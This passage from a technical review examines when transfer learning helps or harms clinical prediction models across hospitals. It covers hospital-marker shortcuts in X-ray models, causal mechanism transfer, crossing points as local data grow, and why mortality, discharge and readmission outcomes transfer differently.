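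Selection into a dataset produces covariate shift if it depends only on recorded predictors, and acts like a change in prevalence if it depends only on the outcome. If it depends on both, the model's weights can be wrong for a new population. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 200 have diabetes and 10% have gallstones, whether or not they have diabetes. The source hospital has records for everyone with either condition but for only half of the remaining 720 people. In its records, 20 of 200 people with diabetes have gallstones (10%), compared with 80 of 440 people without diabetes (18%), so diabetes appears to protect against gallstones. In a target population where both diseases behave the same way but everyone has a record, the association disappears, and the source model overestimates the risk of gallstones for people without diabetes, who are the majority.

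### The model relies on a hospital's own marks

An X-ray can show marks of the hospital that took it, such as a watermark, a metal token that a technician placed beside the patient, or the contrast typical of one manufacturer's machine. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the hospital to both the mark and the disease, because the disease is more common among some hospitals' patients. The mark therefore predicts the disease in pooled data, although it may not help identify who is ill within any one hospital.

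Recognising a hospital from a mark on the image can help a model at the hospitals that supplied its data, because the hospital's identity tells it the prevalence there. At a new hospital, the mark may be missing or may go with a different prevalence. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) drew attention to uneven performance across hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions.

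*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that pooling data from different hospitals can make the hospital itself a misleading predictor of disease. The study used four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital. Fluid in the lungs was present in 26.0% of images from one hospital and 1.2% from another. A network that recognised the hospital could therefore give an image from the first hospital odds of fluid 28 times as high as one from the second, before using any sign of disease.

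Compton and colleagues trained networks on images from one hospital or from two, then tested them on new images from both. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy in any of four groups, the ill and the healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images reduced this lowest accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though two of the four groups came from that hospital. When they kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing the diagnosis from the hospital gives the right answer and fell in the others, as expected if the network relied on the hospital.

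The worst group could be at either hospital, so the 43% is not a rate of negative transfer for a target hospital. Accuracy within a group also depends on the risk cutoff, so some of the changes may reflect the level of the predicted risks rather than how well the network ranked patients. Still, the pattern across diseases fits the explanation. Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts, which were easier for the networks to detect, and often did harm with pneumonia, which was harder. When the signs of a disease are faint, a network gains more from using the hospital as a clue. Discarding images until both hospitals had the same prevalence often, but not always, helped.

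The features that distinguish one hospital's images from another's may come from the machine rather than the hospital. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* describes a network for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays, trained on different combinations of images from two institutions and three manufacturers' devices. Adding another institution's images left performance on the original kind of image unchanged, but adding images from another manufacturer's device reduced it by up to 8%, which is negative transfer from pooling. This suggests that a hospital's own old images could cause the same problem after it buys a new machine.

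Larger models haven't removed the problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews foundation models, which are networks trained on very large image collections for others to adapt. One study it covers tested 20 such models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several grouped the images more by centre than by biology.

Being able to identify the hospital from a model's internal features doesn't prove that its predictions depend on the hospital, according to *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026). The review cites stronger evidence from tests of ten tissue-image models, whose errors were linked to confusion between images from the same centre. It may be possible to remove the hospital information with little loss in disease identification. In another study cited in the review, researchers altered one model's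 features so that the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

### Transferring the mechanism itself

If two populations have different risks at the same predictor values but share an underlying mechanism, a hospital could try to transfer the mechanism instead of the predictions. Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer*, developed a method to do this with very few target records. They assume that independent hidden components generate every record, including the outcome, through a function that is the same in all populations, and that only the distributions of the components differ. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, call this kind of difference independent-component shift.

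Suppose each record consists of a household's income X and its spending Y. One component sets income, and spending is income plus a second component, which represents the household's habits. The method has three steps:

1. It estimates f from several source populations, using a neural network that can also run backwards, from records to components.
2. It runs f backwards on the target's records and recombines the components. The records (1, 3) and (2, 2) have components (1, 2) and (2, 0), and swapping the second components gives (1, 0) and (2, 2).
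3. It runs f forwards to turn the new combinations into artificial records, here (1, 1) and (2, 4), and trains the prediction model on these together with the real ones.

With four variables, six real records yield 6⁴, or 1,296, combinations. Teshima and colleagues proved that if f is exactly right, no other unbiased estimator of a model's error in the target has a lower variance.

They tested the method on petrol consumption per car in 18 countries over 19 years, with income, petrol price and the number of cars per person as predictors. Each country in turn was the target, with six randomly chosen years of its data used for training and the rest for testing, and they repeated this ten times. By their count, training on the other countries alone or pooling them with the target did worse than the local-only model in 12 of the 18 countries, although the average errors they report show this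 in 11. For Germany, the pooled model's squared error was about 12 times that of the local-only model.

Mechanism transfer beat the local-only model in 12 countries and did worse in six, though in several of those the difference was well within the variation between repetitions. It reduced the local-only error by 61% for Germany and 68% for the United States. For the Netherlands, simply using the other countries' data cut the local-only error by nearly three-quarters, while mechanism transfer did not reduce it. Teshima and colleagues suspect that Ireland and Italy, where the method also did worse than local training, have a different causal mechanism f.

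If f does differ, the method can do harm that is not visible in the artificial records. Suppose that in the target, spending rises by 2 for each unit of income instead of by 1. Running the source's f backwards gives Y − X as the second component, which in the target still depends on income. Recombining the components breaks that dependence, so the artificial records have a slope of exactly 1, however many real records the target has. The result is the source's slope with the target's average, as if the hospital had only recalibrated the intercept of a linear model. The few real records in the training data barely change this. The error bound that Teshima and colleagues derive for their method includes a term for the error in f that does not shrink as target data accumulate.

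The method also assumes that the records contain every relevant variable, so it would not apply to the hospital example, where severity was unrecorded. Teshima and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment policies would break their assumption, and suggest looking for groups of hospitals that follow the same treatment criteria. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 studies, concludes that it remains unclear when mechanisms that hold across hospitals can be reliably identified. It adds that forcing a model to ignore every difference between populations may remove information that doctors need. Teshima and colleagues recommend cross-validating on the target's records to decide whether to fall back on a simpler model, but with only six records that comparison would be very noisy.

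## How does the benefit change as a hospital gathers its own data?

Pooling a hospital's records with a large source to estimate one average helps while the hospital has few records of its own and hurts once it has many. Several studies have looked for this pattern in clinical prediction models by training them on increasingly large samples of local patients. The crossing point is the amount of local data at which a local-only model performs as well as one that used the source. Beyond that point, if the method still gives the source a large weight, as pooling does, the local-only model should perform better, making transfer negative. If the source's weight shrinks as local data accumulate, the two models should converge, and the benefit should disappear without turning into harm.

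### Deaths in hospital, with 100 to 2,000 local patients

In *High-dimensional transfer learning with unaligned ordinal responses*, Fu and Yang (2026) predicted which seriously ill patients would die in hospital. They used 7,705 patients from the SUPPORT2 study, 30% of whom died in hospital. The target data recorded whether each of 100 to 2,000 patients died in hospital. The source data came from another 1,000 or 3,000 patients and recorded a related outcome, each patient's condition two months later, on a five-level scale from no serious disability to death. Fu and Yang drew both groups at random from the same study, so the source differed from the target only in its outcome. The experiment shows how the effect of a fixed mismatch changes as local data grow, but not how large the mismatch between two real hospitals would be.

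The comparison included three models. The local-only model was a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. It is a strong baseline because the penalty, whose strength was set by cross-validation, protects it from fitting noise. The pooled model fitted one set of coefficients to both groups. The corrected model started from the pooled coefficients and refitted them to the local patients, with a penalty on every departure from the pooled values. It therefore changes a coefficient only when the better fit to local data outweighs the penalty. In one run with 500 local patients, it changed about ten of the 60 coefficients.

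With 100 or 200 local patients, the pooled model had the lowest log loss, a measure of error that is highest for confident wrong predictions. With 500 or more, the corrected model had the lowest loss and the highest AUROC. A sample of 100 patients contains about 30 deaths, which is probably too few to show which coefficients need correcting.

| 3,000 source and 500 local patients | Log loss | AUROC |
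|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 0.4648 | 0.823 |
| Pooled | 0.4644 | 0.825 |
| Corrected | 0.4586 | 0.829 |

With 500 local patients, pooling had lost almost all its advantage over local training. When Fu and Yang kept the local sample fixed and added source patients, the pooled model got worse, as the formula for a single average predicts. The corrected model improved up to about 2,000 source patients and then levelled off. The corrected model also did better than the local-only model at every local sample size, though with 500 local patients the gain in AUROC was only 0.006.

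### Benefits that shrink or vanish

The curves meet much earlier in a study of kidney function. The glomerular filtration rate, the speed at which the kidneys filter blood, is expensive to measure directly, so doctors usually estimate it from substances in the blood. In *Panel estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR)*, Fino, Inker and colleagues (2024) estimated it from eight such substances in 3,554 people from nine studies, including a general population sample from Pakistan, cancer patients in Brazil and kidney donors in the United States. They used eight of the studies in turn as the target and the others as the source, which gave each target between about 2,500 and 3,400 source records. Their transfer method also pools first and then corrects.

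Transfer was considerably more accurate than a local regression with fewer than 50 local records in a sample of older Americans, and with fewer than 100 in the Pakistani sample. With more records, the two were about equally accurate. This is because transfer can remove only the local regression's error above the unavoidable minimum, and with eight predictors that excess shrinks quickly as records are added. If the predictors are normally distributed, the regression's expected squared error on new patients is 59% above the minimum with 25 records, 22% above it with 50, and 10% above it with 100.

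The local regression in this study had no penalty to shrink its coefficients, and a penalised one might have matched transfer with fewer local records. Even so, transfer's advantage was modest. In one test, Fino and colleagues used 25 local records for training, added artificial errors to one marker in the test data and gave both models the same protection against them. Transfer's typical error was lower in all eight cohorts, but only by 4% to 9%. Among the Brazilian cancer patients and in a trial of African Americans with kidney disease, transfer also needed a larger local sample before it improved on a model trained only on the other studies, so a clinic there with very few records would have gained nothing by adapting that model.

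In *Transfer Learning with Distance Covariance for Random Forest*, Li and Paul (2025) found that the curves for transfer and local training did not meet. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Li and Paul trained one on 35,737 intensive-care patients from large US hospitals to predict death in hospital. They applied it to patients from smaller hospitals, calculated its errors and trained a second forest to predict those errors, favouring the predictors most closely associated with them. They added the two forests' outputs to get the final prediction. The second forest was trained on 100 to 1,500 local patients for hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, and on 100 to 8,000 for hospitals with 100 to 249 beds. Transfer generally predicted better than the same kind of forest trained locally, and it helped most when local data were scarce.

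The local-only forest was a reasonable baseline. With enough data, it often exceeded an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for a boosted-tree model in an earlier study of a similar task. It also drew on source data, because a network trained on the large hospitals' patients had condensed the 385 admission diagnoses into eight numbers that both forests used. However, each target was a group of small hospitals. Li and Paul also tested single hospitals, which is the case that matters to somebody at a small hospital deciding whether to borrow a model. Those results were noisier, and transfer did better in most of the hospitals but not all.

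### Thirty local cases, or none

The best-known claims about transfer are about how much local data it saves. In *Stacking multiple prediction models to optimise performance in local settings*, Ghosh, Gratton and colleagues estimated the saving at about nine-tenths. They took four published British risk scores, for cardiovascular disease, stroke, diabetes and kidney disease, and used them as the only predictors in a new logistic regression. Fitting this "stacked" model meant estimating only an intercept and a weight for each score. They compared it with a local-only model that used the 33 individual predictors behind the scores. Both models had a lasso penalty. The local data were samples from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and each sample included between 10 and 1,000 people who developed cardiovascular disease within ten years.

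With 30 cases, the stacked model reached an AUROC of 0.732, and the local-only model needed 300 cases to do about as well. The stacked model performed consistently better from 30 to 400 cases (about 400 to 5,500 people), so if the local-only model overtakes it at all, it would need more data than that.

The tenfold saving is less impressive next to QRISK3, the published score for cardiovascular disease, which also had an AUROC of 0.732 when used unchanged and with no local cases. Stacking with 100 local cases raised this only to 0.735, while the local-only model scored 0.710. Local data improved calibration much more than discrimination. The observed odds of disease were about a quarter lower than QRISK3 predicted, and stacking removed nearly all of this overestimate. Recalibrating the intercept would probably have done the same.

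Some UK Biobank participants may also have been in the data used to develop the scores. Ghosh and colleagues expect this overlap to affect all the models to a similar degree. That seems too optimistic, because the local-only model didn't use the scores and so couldn't benefit from the overlap.

### Benefits that turn into harm

The clearest example of a benefit turning into negative transfer comes from intensive care. In *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction*, Mutnuri, Stelfox and colleagues (2024) pretrained neural networks on patients from 15 units in Alberta, Canada, then fine-tuned the networks on between 1% and 100% of the training data from a Boston hospital. For predicting death within 30 days, they had 39,317 Canadian patients, four-fifths of whom were used for training, and a Boston training set of about 25,000 patients. Their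 main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that a model classifies correctly.

With 1% of the Boston data (about 250 patients and 31 deaths), the fine-tuned network scored 0.674, and the same network trained only on those patients scored 0.664. The fine-tuned network continued to score higher with up to 50% of the data, but the local-only network scored higher with 75% and 100%. Transfer therefore began to lower the score between about 12,600 and 18,900 local patients.

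For acute kidney injury, transfer did harm with both the smallest and the largest amounts of local data. With 1% of the data, about 210 patients of whom 46 had the injury, the fine-tuned network did worse than both the local network and a local logistic regression. It did best from 5% to 75%, then fell behind the local network again at 100%. The loss at 1% doesn't fit the simple pattern in which transfer helps most when local data are scarcest. The loss at 100% is also puzzling, because fine-tuning a linear model for long enough gives the local-only model, which should remove the loss. Perhaps training stopped too soon, or perhaps a neural network that starts from unsuitable weights settles on a worse solution.

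These crossings are less certain than the reported P values (below 0.001) suggest. Mutnuri and colleagues calculated the P values from 1,000 resamples of the test patients, a method that can make a tiny difference look highly significant. For mortality with 1% of the data, the local network's 95% interval (0.615 to 0.697) fell entirely within the fine-tuned network's (0.576 to 0.708). With 100% of the data, the researchers trained each model only once. A single run can be misleading, as in Bern, where one of Pardo and colleagues' four runs scored far below the others.

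In another study, a model's performance fell when the first local records were added, then improved as more were added. Suh, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Prediction of Postoperative Mortality in Multi-Institutional Data*, predicted death in hospital within 30 days of surgery, using encryption that let three Korean hospitals combine records without revealing them. They started with 162,184 patients from Asan Medical Center and gradually added patients from Ewha Womans University Medical Center. At Ewha, the AUROC was 0.930 with no local records, fell to 0.906 with the first 1,000 and eventually rose to 0.954. Only about one patient in 400 died, so the first 1,000 records would have contained two or three deaths.

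The dip is weak evidence that a little local data does harm. Suh and colleagues report two different AUROCs at Ewha for the model trained only on Asan's data, 0.930 in this experiment and 0.890 elsewhere in the paper, and the difference is larger than the dip. The experiment also couldn't reveal a crossing point, because they did not train a local-only model at each step.

In the comparison that used each hospital's full training data, the local-only model at Seoul National University Hospital had an AUROC of 0.942, and the three pooled models that included the hospital's own records had 0.925 to 0.929. This lower AUROC is negative transfer, although the confidence intervals overlap. Pooling with Asan's records did improve the Seoul National model's area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the patients a model flags go on to die, from 0.123 to 0.171. The other two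 combinations made it worse. At Ewha, pooling did not lower the AUROC, which was 0.952 for the local-only model and 0.952 to 0.957 for the pooled ones.

### A weak baseline can create the benefit

The point at which a local-only model catches up with a transferred one depends on how good the local-only model is. One example is *SurvivEHR*, a foundation model that Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) pretrained on 7.6 billion events in the primary care records of 23 million patients in England. They fine-tuned it to predict five-year outcomes, including new high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease in people with type 2 diabetes. They then reduced the number of diabetes patients available for fine-tuning from 572,096. Pretraining helped substantially mainly when there were fewer than 100,000 patients, and it made the results more stable from run to run.

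They then repeated the tests using only patients from North East England. The table gives the C-index. As with the AUROC, higher is better.

| Outcome within five years | Same network, local-only | Fine-tuned | Cox regression, local-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.524 | 0.825 | 0.776 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.620 | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| Any new long-term condition | 0.614 | 0.640 | 0.595 |

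For high blood pressure, the transfer gain of 0.301 overstates the benefit because the local-only network performed so poorly. It scored 0.524, barely better than guessing. Cox regression, a standard method for this kind of outcome, scored 0.776 with patients from the same region, so the data clearly contained information that the network failed to learn.

With the full national cohort, the fine-tuned network scored 0.824 and the same network without pretraining scored 0.816, a gain of only 0.008. However, the fine-tuned network's advantage over Cox regression was nearly the same nationally (0.055) as in the North East (0.049). Much of that advantage probably comes from using each patient's full history, since the network beat Cox regression nationally even without pretraining.

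The results for cardiovascular disease go the other way. Fine-tuning's gain over the same network trained without transfer was 0.043 nationally and only 0.017 in the North East, although transfer should help more when data are scarcer. Fine-tuning still helped in the region, so this isn't negative transfer. But Cox regression ranked the region's patients better than the fine-tuned model did, and would have been the better choice if ranking were the only goal. The fine-tuned model had the lower Brier score, 0.0400 against 0.0415, so its predicted risks were slightly more accurate overall.

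Gadd and colleagues had also pretrained SurvivEHR on practices from the whole country, so the North East was not a new population for it. The test shows how much a national model can help in one of its own regions, which is an easier problem than moving the model to another health system.

The Boston results also depend on the baseline model. Logistic regression did poorly on balanced accuracy, which depends on the risk cutoff, but often had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned networks. For length of stay in intensive care, a local lasso regression had a lower average error than the fine-tuned network with 5% and 10% of the data. The network had the lower error at 25%, or about 6,200 patients. A hospital choosing between these two models would have benefited from transfer only after collecting data on thousands of patients.

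A comparison can also understate how much local data a hospital needs. Guo and colleagues reported in 2024 that a foundation model from Stanford matched a fully trained local baseline with under 1% of the labelled examples. However, they had first pretrained the model further on local data, and the 1% excludes the records used for that. For an outcome such as death in hospital, the label usually comes with the record, so a hospital short of labels is often short of records too and couldn't repeat the pretraining on the same scale.

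### Patients or events?

The value of local data depends on the share of patients who had the outcome as well as the number of patients. In a logistic regression, the information from one patient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the patient's risk. This is 0.21 at the 30% mortality in SUPPORT2 and 0.0024 at Ewha's 0.24%, so one SUPPORT2 patient provides about as much information as 88 surgical patients at Ewha. When an outcome is rare, p(1 − p) is nearly equal to p, so the total information grows with the number of events.

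The number of events therefore ought to be the better guide to the crossing point. Yet it varies widely between studies too.

| Outcome and study | Local patients when transfer stopped helping | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, pooling (Fu and Yang) | About 500 | About 150 |
| Cardiovascular disease (Ghosh and colleagues) | Above 5,500, if at all | Above 400 |
| Death within 30 days (Mutnuri and colleagues) | 12,600 to 18,900 | 1,600 to 2,300 |
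| Acute kidney injury (Mutnuri and colleagues) | 16,000 to 21,400 | 3,500 to 4,600 |
| Death after surgery, Seoul National (Suh and colleagues) | 28,200 or fewer | 94 or fewer |

The event counts at the crossing differ by a factor of nearly 50. One reason is that a neural network has far more weights to estimate than a logistic regression, so training it from scratch takes more events. Another is that some sources match their targets better than others. Pooling reduced the AUROC at Seoul National, which had about 94 deaths to train on, but not at Ewha, which had about 190. If the sources had been equally good, Seoul National should have gained more because it had fewer deaths.

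None of these studies varied the number of events while keeping the number of patients fixed, so the case for counting events rather than patients rests on statistical theory. Their results are more consistent when there are very few events. With about 30 events, transfer did better than local training for hospital deaths in SUPPORT2 (100 patients), deaths in Boston (250) and cardiovascular disease in UK Biobank (about 415). The exception was acute kidney injury in Boston, with 46 cases. The kidney-function study predicted a measured value instead of an event, so every patient helped to fit the model. Because of this, and because there were only eight predictors, local regression could match transfer with 50 to 100 patients.

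## Why do some clinical outcomes transfer between hospitals and countries better than others?

A model trained elsewhere can help a hospital predict one outcome but not another, even when the hospital has plenty of records of both. A common explanation is that some outcomes depend mainly on patients' physiology and others on how the hospital is run. Very low blood pressure endangers life in both Boston and Bern, but the day a patient leaves intensive care also depends on whether a ward has a free bed. If this explanation is right, models that predict death should transfer well, and those that predict discharge or readmission should transfer badly.

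### Death and discharge in intensive care

Pardo and colleagues reached this conclusion after transferring their Boston model to Amsterdam, Bern and a database of many US hospitals. The model is two neural networks with the same design and the same 16 inputs, mostly measures of organ function. One network predicts death in intensive care, and the other predicts discharge within 48 hours. The table gives AUROCs, and its local-only figures are medians (for death) or averages (for discharge) over several training runs.

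| Outcome and target | Direct transfer | Local-only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| Death, US hospitals | 0.834 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| Death, Bern | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.986 |
| Discharge, Amsterdam | 0.651 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| Discharge, US hospitals | 0.552 | 0.716 | 0.698 |
| Discharge, Bern | 0.570 | 0.759 | 0.734 |

The unchanged discharge network scored badly, but even a local network can't predict discharge very well. A fairer measure is the unchanged Boston network's advantage over chance as a share of the local network's advantage. This share was 74% in the US hospitals and 78% in Bern for death, but only 24% and 27% for discharge. These figures support the physiological explanation, but the order was reversed in Amsterdam, where the Boston network kept nearly half of the advantage for discharge and none of it for death.

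The failure in Amsterdam probably has more to do with this network than with how patients die there. Pardo and colleagues cite another team's mortality model that scored about 0.87 in Amsterdam without local adaptation. They blame the failure on differences in patients and measurement practice, after checking that the units matched. However, the unchanged network received inputs scaled to Boston's data, whereas all the retrained networks used local scaling. They didn't test rescaling the unchanged network's inputs to Amsterdam's data, which would have required no outcome data.

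Fine-tuning and training from scratch both made the mortality network very accurate everywhere. Fine-tuning beat the typical local run by 0.005 to 0.015. None of the targets was short of data, since even Amsterdam and Bern had about 7,000 training stays each. Bern, which had the fewest deaths (roughly 700), gained the most.

A more practical benefit was reliability. One of four local runs failed in the US database, with an AUROC of 0.77, as one of four had in Bern. None failed in Amsterdam, where 17% of patients died, compared with 9% in Bern and 6.5% in the US hospitals. Pardo and colleagues conclude that failures are more likely when deaths are rare and that starting from the Boston weights prevents them. They didn't test whether other starting weights or resampling the data would work as well. A hospital could also train several networks without using another hospital's weights and keep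 the one that does best on held-out local records.

The discharge results do not establish that transfer does harm. The table seems to show negative transfer in all three places, by 0.008 to 0.025, but it does not allow for each patient's overlapping time windows. When Pardo and colleagues allowed for these by resampling whole stays, local training was ahead by only 0.005 in the US hospitals (95% interval 0.002 to 0.008), and fine-tuning was ahead by 0.017 in Amsterdam (0.009 to 0.025). They couldn't run this analysis for Bern. Resampling stays should widen an interval without reversing the result, so the Amsterdam figure may also depend on which local run they used, since those runs had a standard deviation of 0.025. They advise training discharge networks locally partly because they believe discharge is an organisational outcome, which is the point in question.

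The comparison between outcomes also depends on timing. Pardo and colleagues scored the mortality network on the last 48 hours of each stay, when the task is to distinguish dying patients from those almost well enough to leave. They scored the discharge network at several points during the stay. When they moved the mortality window back by 72 hours, the fine-tuned network's AUROC in Bern fell from 0.986 to 0.729, about the same as for discharge. They had trained it only on final windows, so a network trained for early warning might do better. They didn't compare transfer with local training at these earlier times, so we don't know whether death transfers better than discharge when the two are equally hard to predict.

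Death in intensive care often follows a decision to limit treatment, so it doesn't depend on physiology alone. Pardo and colleagues could exclude patients with orders to limit treatment only where a database recorded those orders. Local practice also affects their data on survivors, because each survivor's final window ends when the unit decides to discharge the patient.

The method of fine-tuning made a bigger difference than the choice of outcome. Each network has a layer that reads how the measurements change over time, followed by layers that turn the result into a probability. When Pardo and colleagues froze the time layer and retrained only the final ones, the AUROC for death in Amsterdam was 0.926, well below the local network's 0.963, so there was negative transfer even for the supposedly transferable outcome. Retraining the time layer and freezing the rest gave 0.973, almost as good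 as retraining everything. This fits poorly with the physiological explanation, because one would expect the time layer to contain whatever the network had learned about physiology.

### From Taiwan to the United States

There is little other evidence on why some outcomes transfer better than others, because researchers mostly predict death. The review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found that 329 of 572 studies predicted short-term mortality. The next most common outcomes were sepsis and the failure of particular organs. Only 84 studies tested a model on outside data, and 77 of those used at least one US dataset.

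*Bridging the EHR Divide* (Zhang, 2026) compared a wider range of outcomes. The source was Taiwan's national health insurance database, with records of 3.98 million patients. For each outcome, Zhang pretrained a separate network to give similar internal descriptions to patients who later had that outcome, then fine-tuned it on US records. The scores below, for a Boston hospital, are areas under the precision-recall curve. This measure tends to be low for rare outcomes, so it makes sense to compare scores only within a row.

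| Outcome in Boston | No pretraining | Pretrained on Taiwan | Pretrained on Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.421 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.593 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.683 |

Compared with no pretraining, pretraining on the Taiwanese data improved predictions of long hospital stays the most, which ought to depend heavily on local practice. It barely improved predictions of readmission.

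But the network without pretraining was a weak baseline. Pretraining on Boston used only patients who were already in the Boston training set, yet it raised the score for long stays by 0.129. The fine-tuning settings may explain this. Most of the network was frozen for the first three passes through the data, then trained at a hundredth of the final layers' learning rate. If the network without pretraining used the same settings, most of its weights would have stayed close to their random starting values.

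If pretraining counts as part of the algorithm, the local-only baseline is the model pretrained on Boston, and transfer was negative for all three outcomes. Performance fell by 0.045 for long stays, 0.024 for death and 0.001 for readmission, though the drop for readmission is within the variation between runs. Long stays therefore had either the largest gain or the largest loss, depending on the baseline. Zhang didn't test pretraining on Taiwan and then on Boston, which might have beaten pretraining on either alone.

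Zhang's main evidence that diseases transfer better comes from a benchmark of Stanford patients. At one stage, the Taiwanese network had only 16 local patients with each outcome and 16 without it. The published models used for comparison were a foundation model that had already learned from Stanford's records and three standard methods (logistic regression and two kinds of tree model) that had only the local examples.

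| Outcome at Stanford | Pretrained on Taiwan | Stanford foundation model | Best of three standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack within a year | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| Pancreatic cancer within a year | 0.151 | 0.123 | 0.086 |
| Lupus within a year | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Long stay | 0.355 | 0.337 | 0.324 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.243 | 0.297 | 0.205 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.090 | 0.181 | 0.086 |

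The Taiwanese network was also the best at predicting high blood pressure and high cholesterol, but it was clearly worse than the Stanford foundation model at predicting readmission and intensive care admission. Zhang suggests that the onset of disease depends on biology that populations share, while admissions depend on local care and resources, but cautions that the experiments don't isolate the cause.

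The last column shows that the Taiwanese network beat the standard methods for every outcome, though only narrowly for intensive-care admission. So the admission results don't show that Taiwanese data did harm. They suggest that training on Stanford's own patients helped more than training on Taiwanese patients for predicting admissions, and less for predicting diseases. The comparison is uneven, because the Taiwanese network had been trained to predict the specific outcome and the Stanford model had not.

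Missing data may also help explain the weak results on intensive care. The Taiwanese records contain codes for diagnoses, procedures and medication, but no laboratory results or vital signs. Those measurements are probably more useful for predicting whether someone needs intensive care during a hospital stay than whether they develop high blood pressure within a year.

The advantage for diseases also depended on the amount of local data. With all the Stanford training data, the Taiwanese network scored 0.305 for pancreatic cancer, while a random forest scored 0.472. The network also scored lower for lupus.

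### Hard to transfer, or hard to predict?

Readmission models tend to score poorly both at new hospitals and at their own, so a low score after transfer is weak evidence that the transfer failed. *The CRITICAL Records Integrated Standardization Pipeline (CRISP)* (2025) used records from several institutions, and its best models reached AUROCs of 0.814 and 0.835 for death within 7 and 30 days, but between 0.619 and 0.755 for readmission. Similarly, in Zhang's results for readmission in Boston, the Taiwanese data added only 0.007, but pretraining on Boston's own patients added only 0.008.

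Readmission predictions can transfer well between hospitals. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports tests in Boston of language models fine-tuned on readmission data from either New York or Boston. For Lang1, a model built for hospital tasks, training on Boston data gave an AUROC only 1.2% higher than training on New York data. For Llama-3.2-1B, a general-purpose model, the New York data gave an AUROC 2.5% higher, probably because it had more labelled examples. The paper also reports that the New York models transferred well for death and length of stay.

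In the second case, an unadapted model from another city outperformed a local one on an outcome that is supposed to depend on local practice. Perhaps New York and Boston hospitals discharge and readmit patients in similar ways because they belong to the same national health system. If so, it is useful to compare practice at the two specific hospitals, since it can differ little even for an organisational outcome.

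### Local practice also affects the predictors

A model of a physiological outcome can still depend on local practice through its predictors. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so the number and timing of tests help predict death, whatever the results. How well they predict it depends on the hospital's routines. If one hospital measures every patient's blood gases every four hours, and another measures them that often only when a patient deteriorates, frequent measurements are a bad sign only at the second hospital.

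*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) separates the measured values over time from the pattern of measurements. In a model trained in Boston, adding the pattern to the values lowered the log loss there by 0.0056. When researchers applied the model to the US multi-hospital database, the same addition raised the log loss by 0.0011, although the 95% interval (−0.0009 to 0.0036) includes zero. When every hospital was weighted equally, the increase was 0.0034 and the interval excluded zero. Adding the pattern helped at 48% of the hospitals.

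When the researchers trained the model on the multi-hospital database instead, the measurement patterns lowered the log loss both at hospitals the model had not seen and in Boston. Data from one hospital don't show which of its habits most hospitals share, but training on many hospitals can make the model rely more on the shared ones. Information about practice may therefore transfer if the source data are varied enough.

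Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, applied transfer learning across diagnoses instead of hospitals, using the same US database. Their transfer models consistently predicted death better than models trained on a single diagnosis. The patients came from the same group of hospitals, so differences in practice were less of an obstacle. The result suggests that what makes critical illness fatal is partly the same across diagnoses.

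Outcomes that are equally physiological can also transfer differently. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model trained with German diagnosis codes and applied, without adaptation, to the Boston hospital and to a separate group of cancer patients. It transferred best for kidney and metabolic disease. The AUROC for kidney disease was 0.694 in Boston and 0.668 in the other group, and for some advanced kidney conditions it reached 0.85 in Boston. Performance declined for cardiovascular disease and infections. The model's inputs are probably the reason. Doctors diagnose kidney disease largely from blood tests, so a model that uses blood tests has an almost direct measure of it. Those tests provide only indirect evidence of heart disease, and indirect evidence is more likely to vary between populations.

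### Deaths in Spain and the United Kingdom

Mortality models transferred poorly between primary care populations in Spain and the United Kingdom. In *Is fine-tuning useful in EHR-based prediction models?*, Carrasco-Ribelles, Cabrera-Bean and colleagues (2025) used the records of 1,456,052 people in Spain and 1,507,736 in the United Kingdom, all aged 65 or over. They trained a neural network in each country to predict death within a year, applied it in the other country and then fine-tuned it there. Fine-tuning improved calibration and increased performance by 1.8% to 15.5% over direct transfer, but the fine-tuned networks performed 14% to 20% worse than those trained in the target country from the start.

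This is negative transfer for death, the standard example of a physiological outcome. Old people in Spain and Britain probably don't die for reasons different enough to explain it. With about 1.5 million local patients, a network has very little left to learn from another country, so fine-tuning could at best roughly match training on local data alone. It should reach that level even from a useless source if it continues for long enough, so a shortfall of 14% or more suggests that the source's influence lasted too long.

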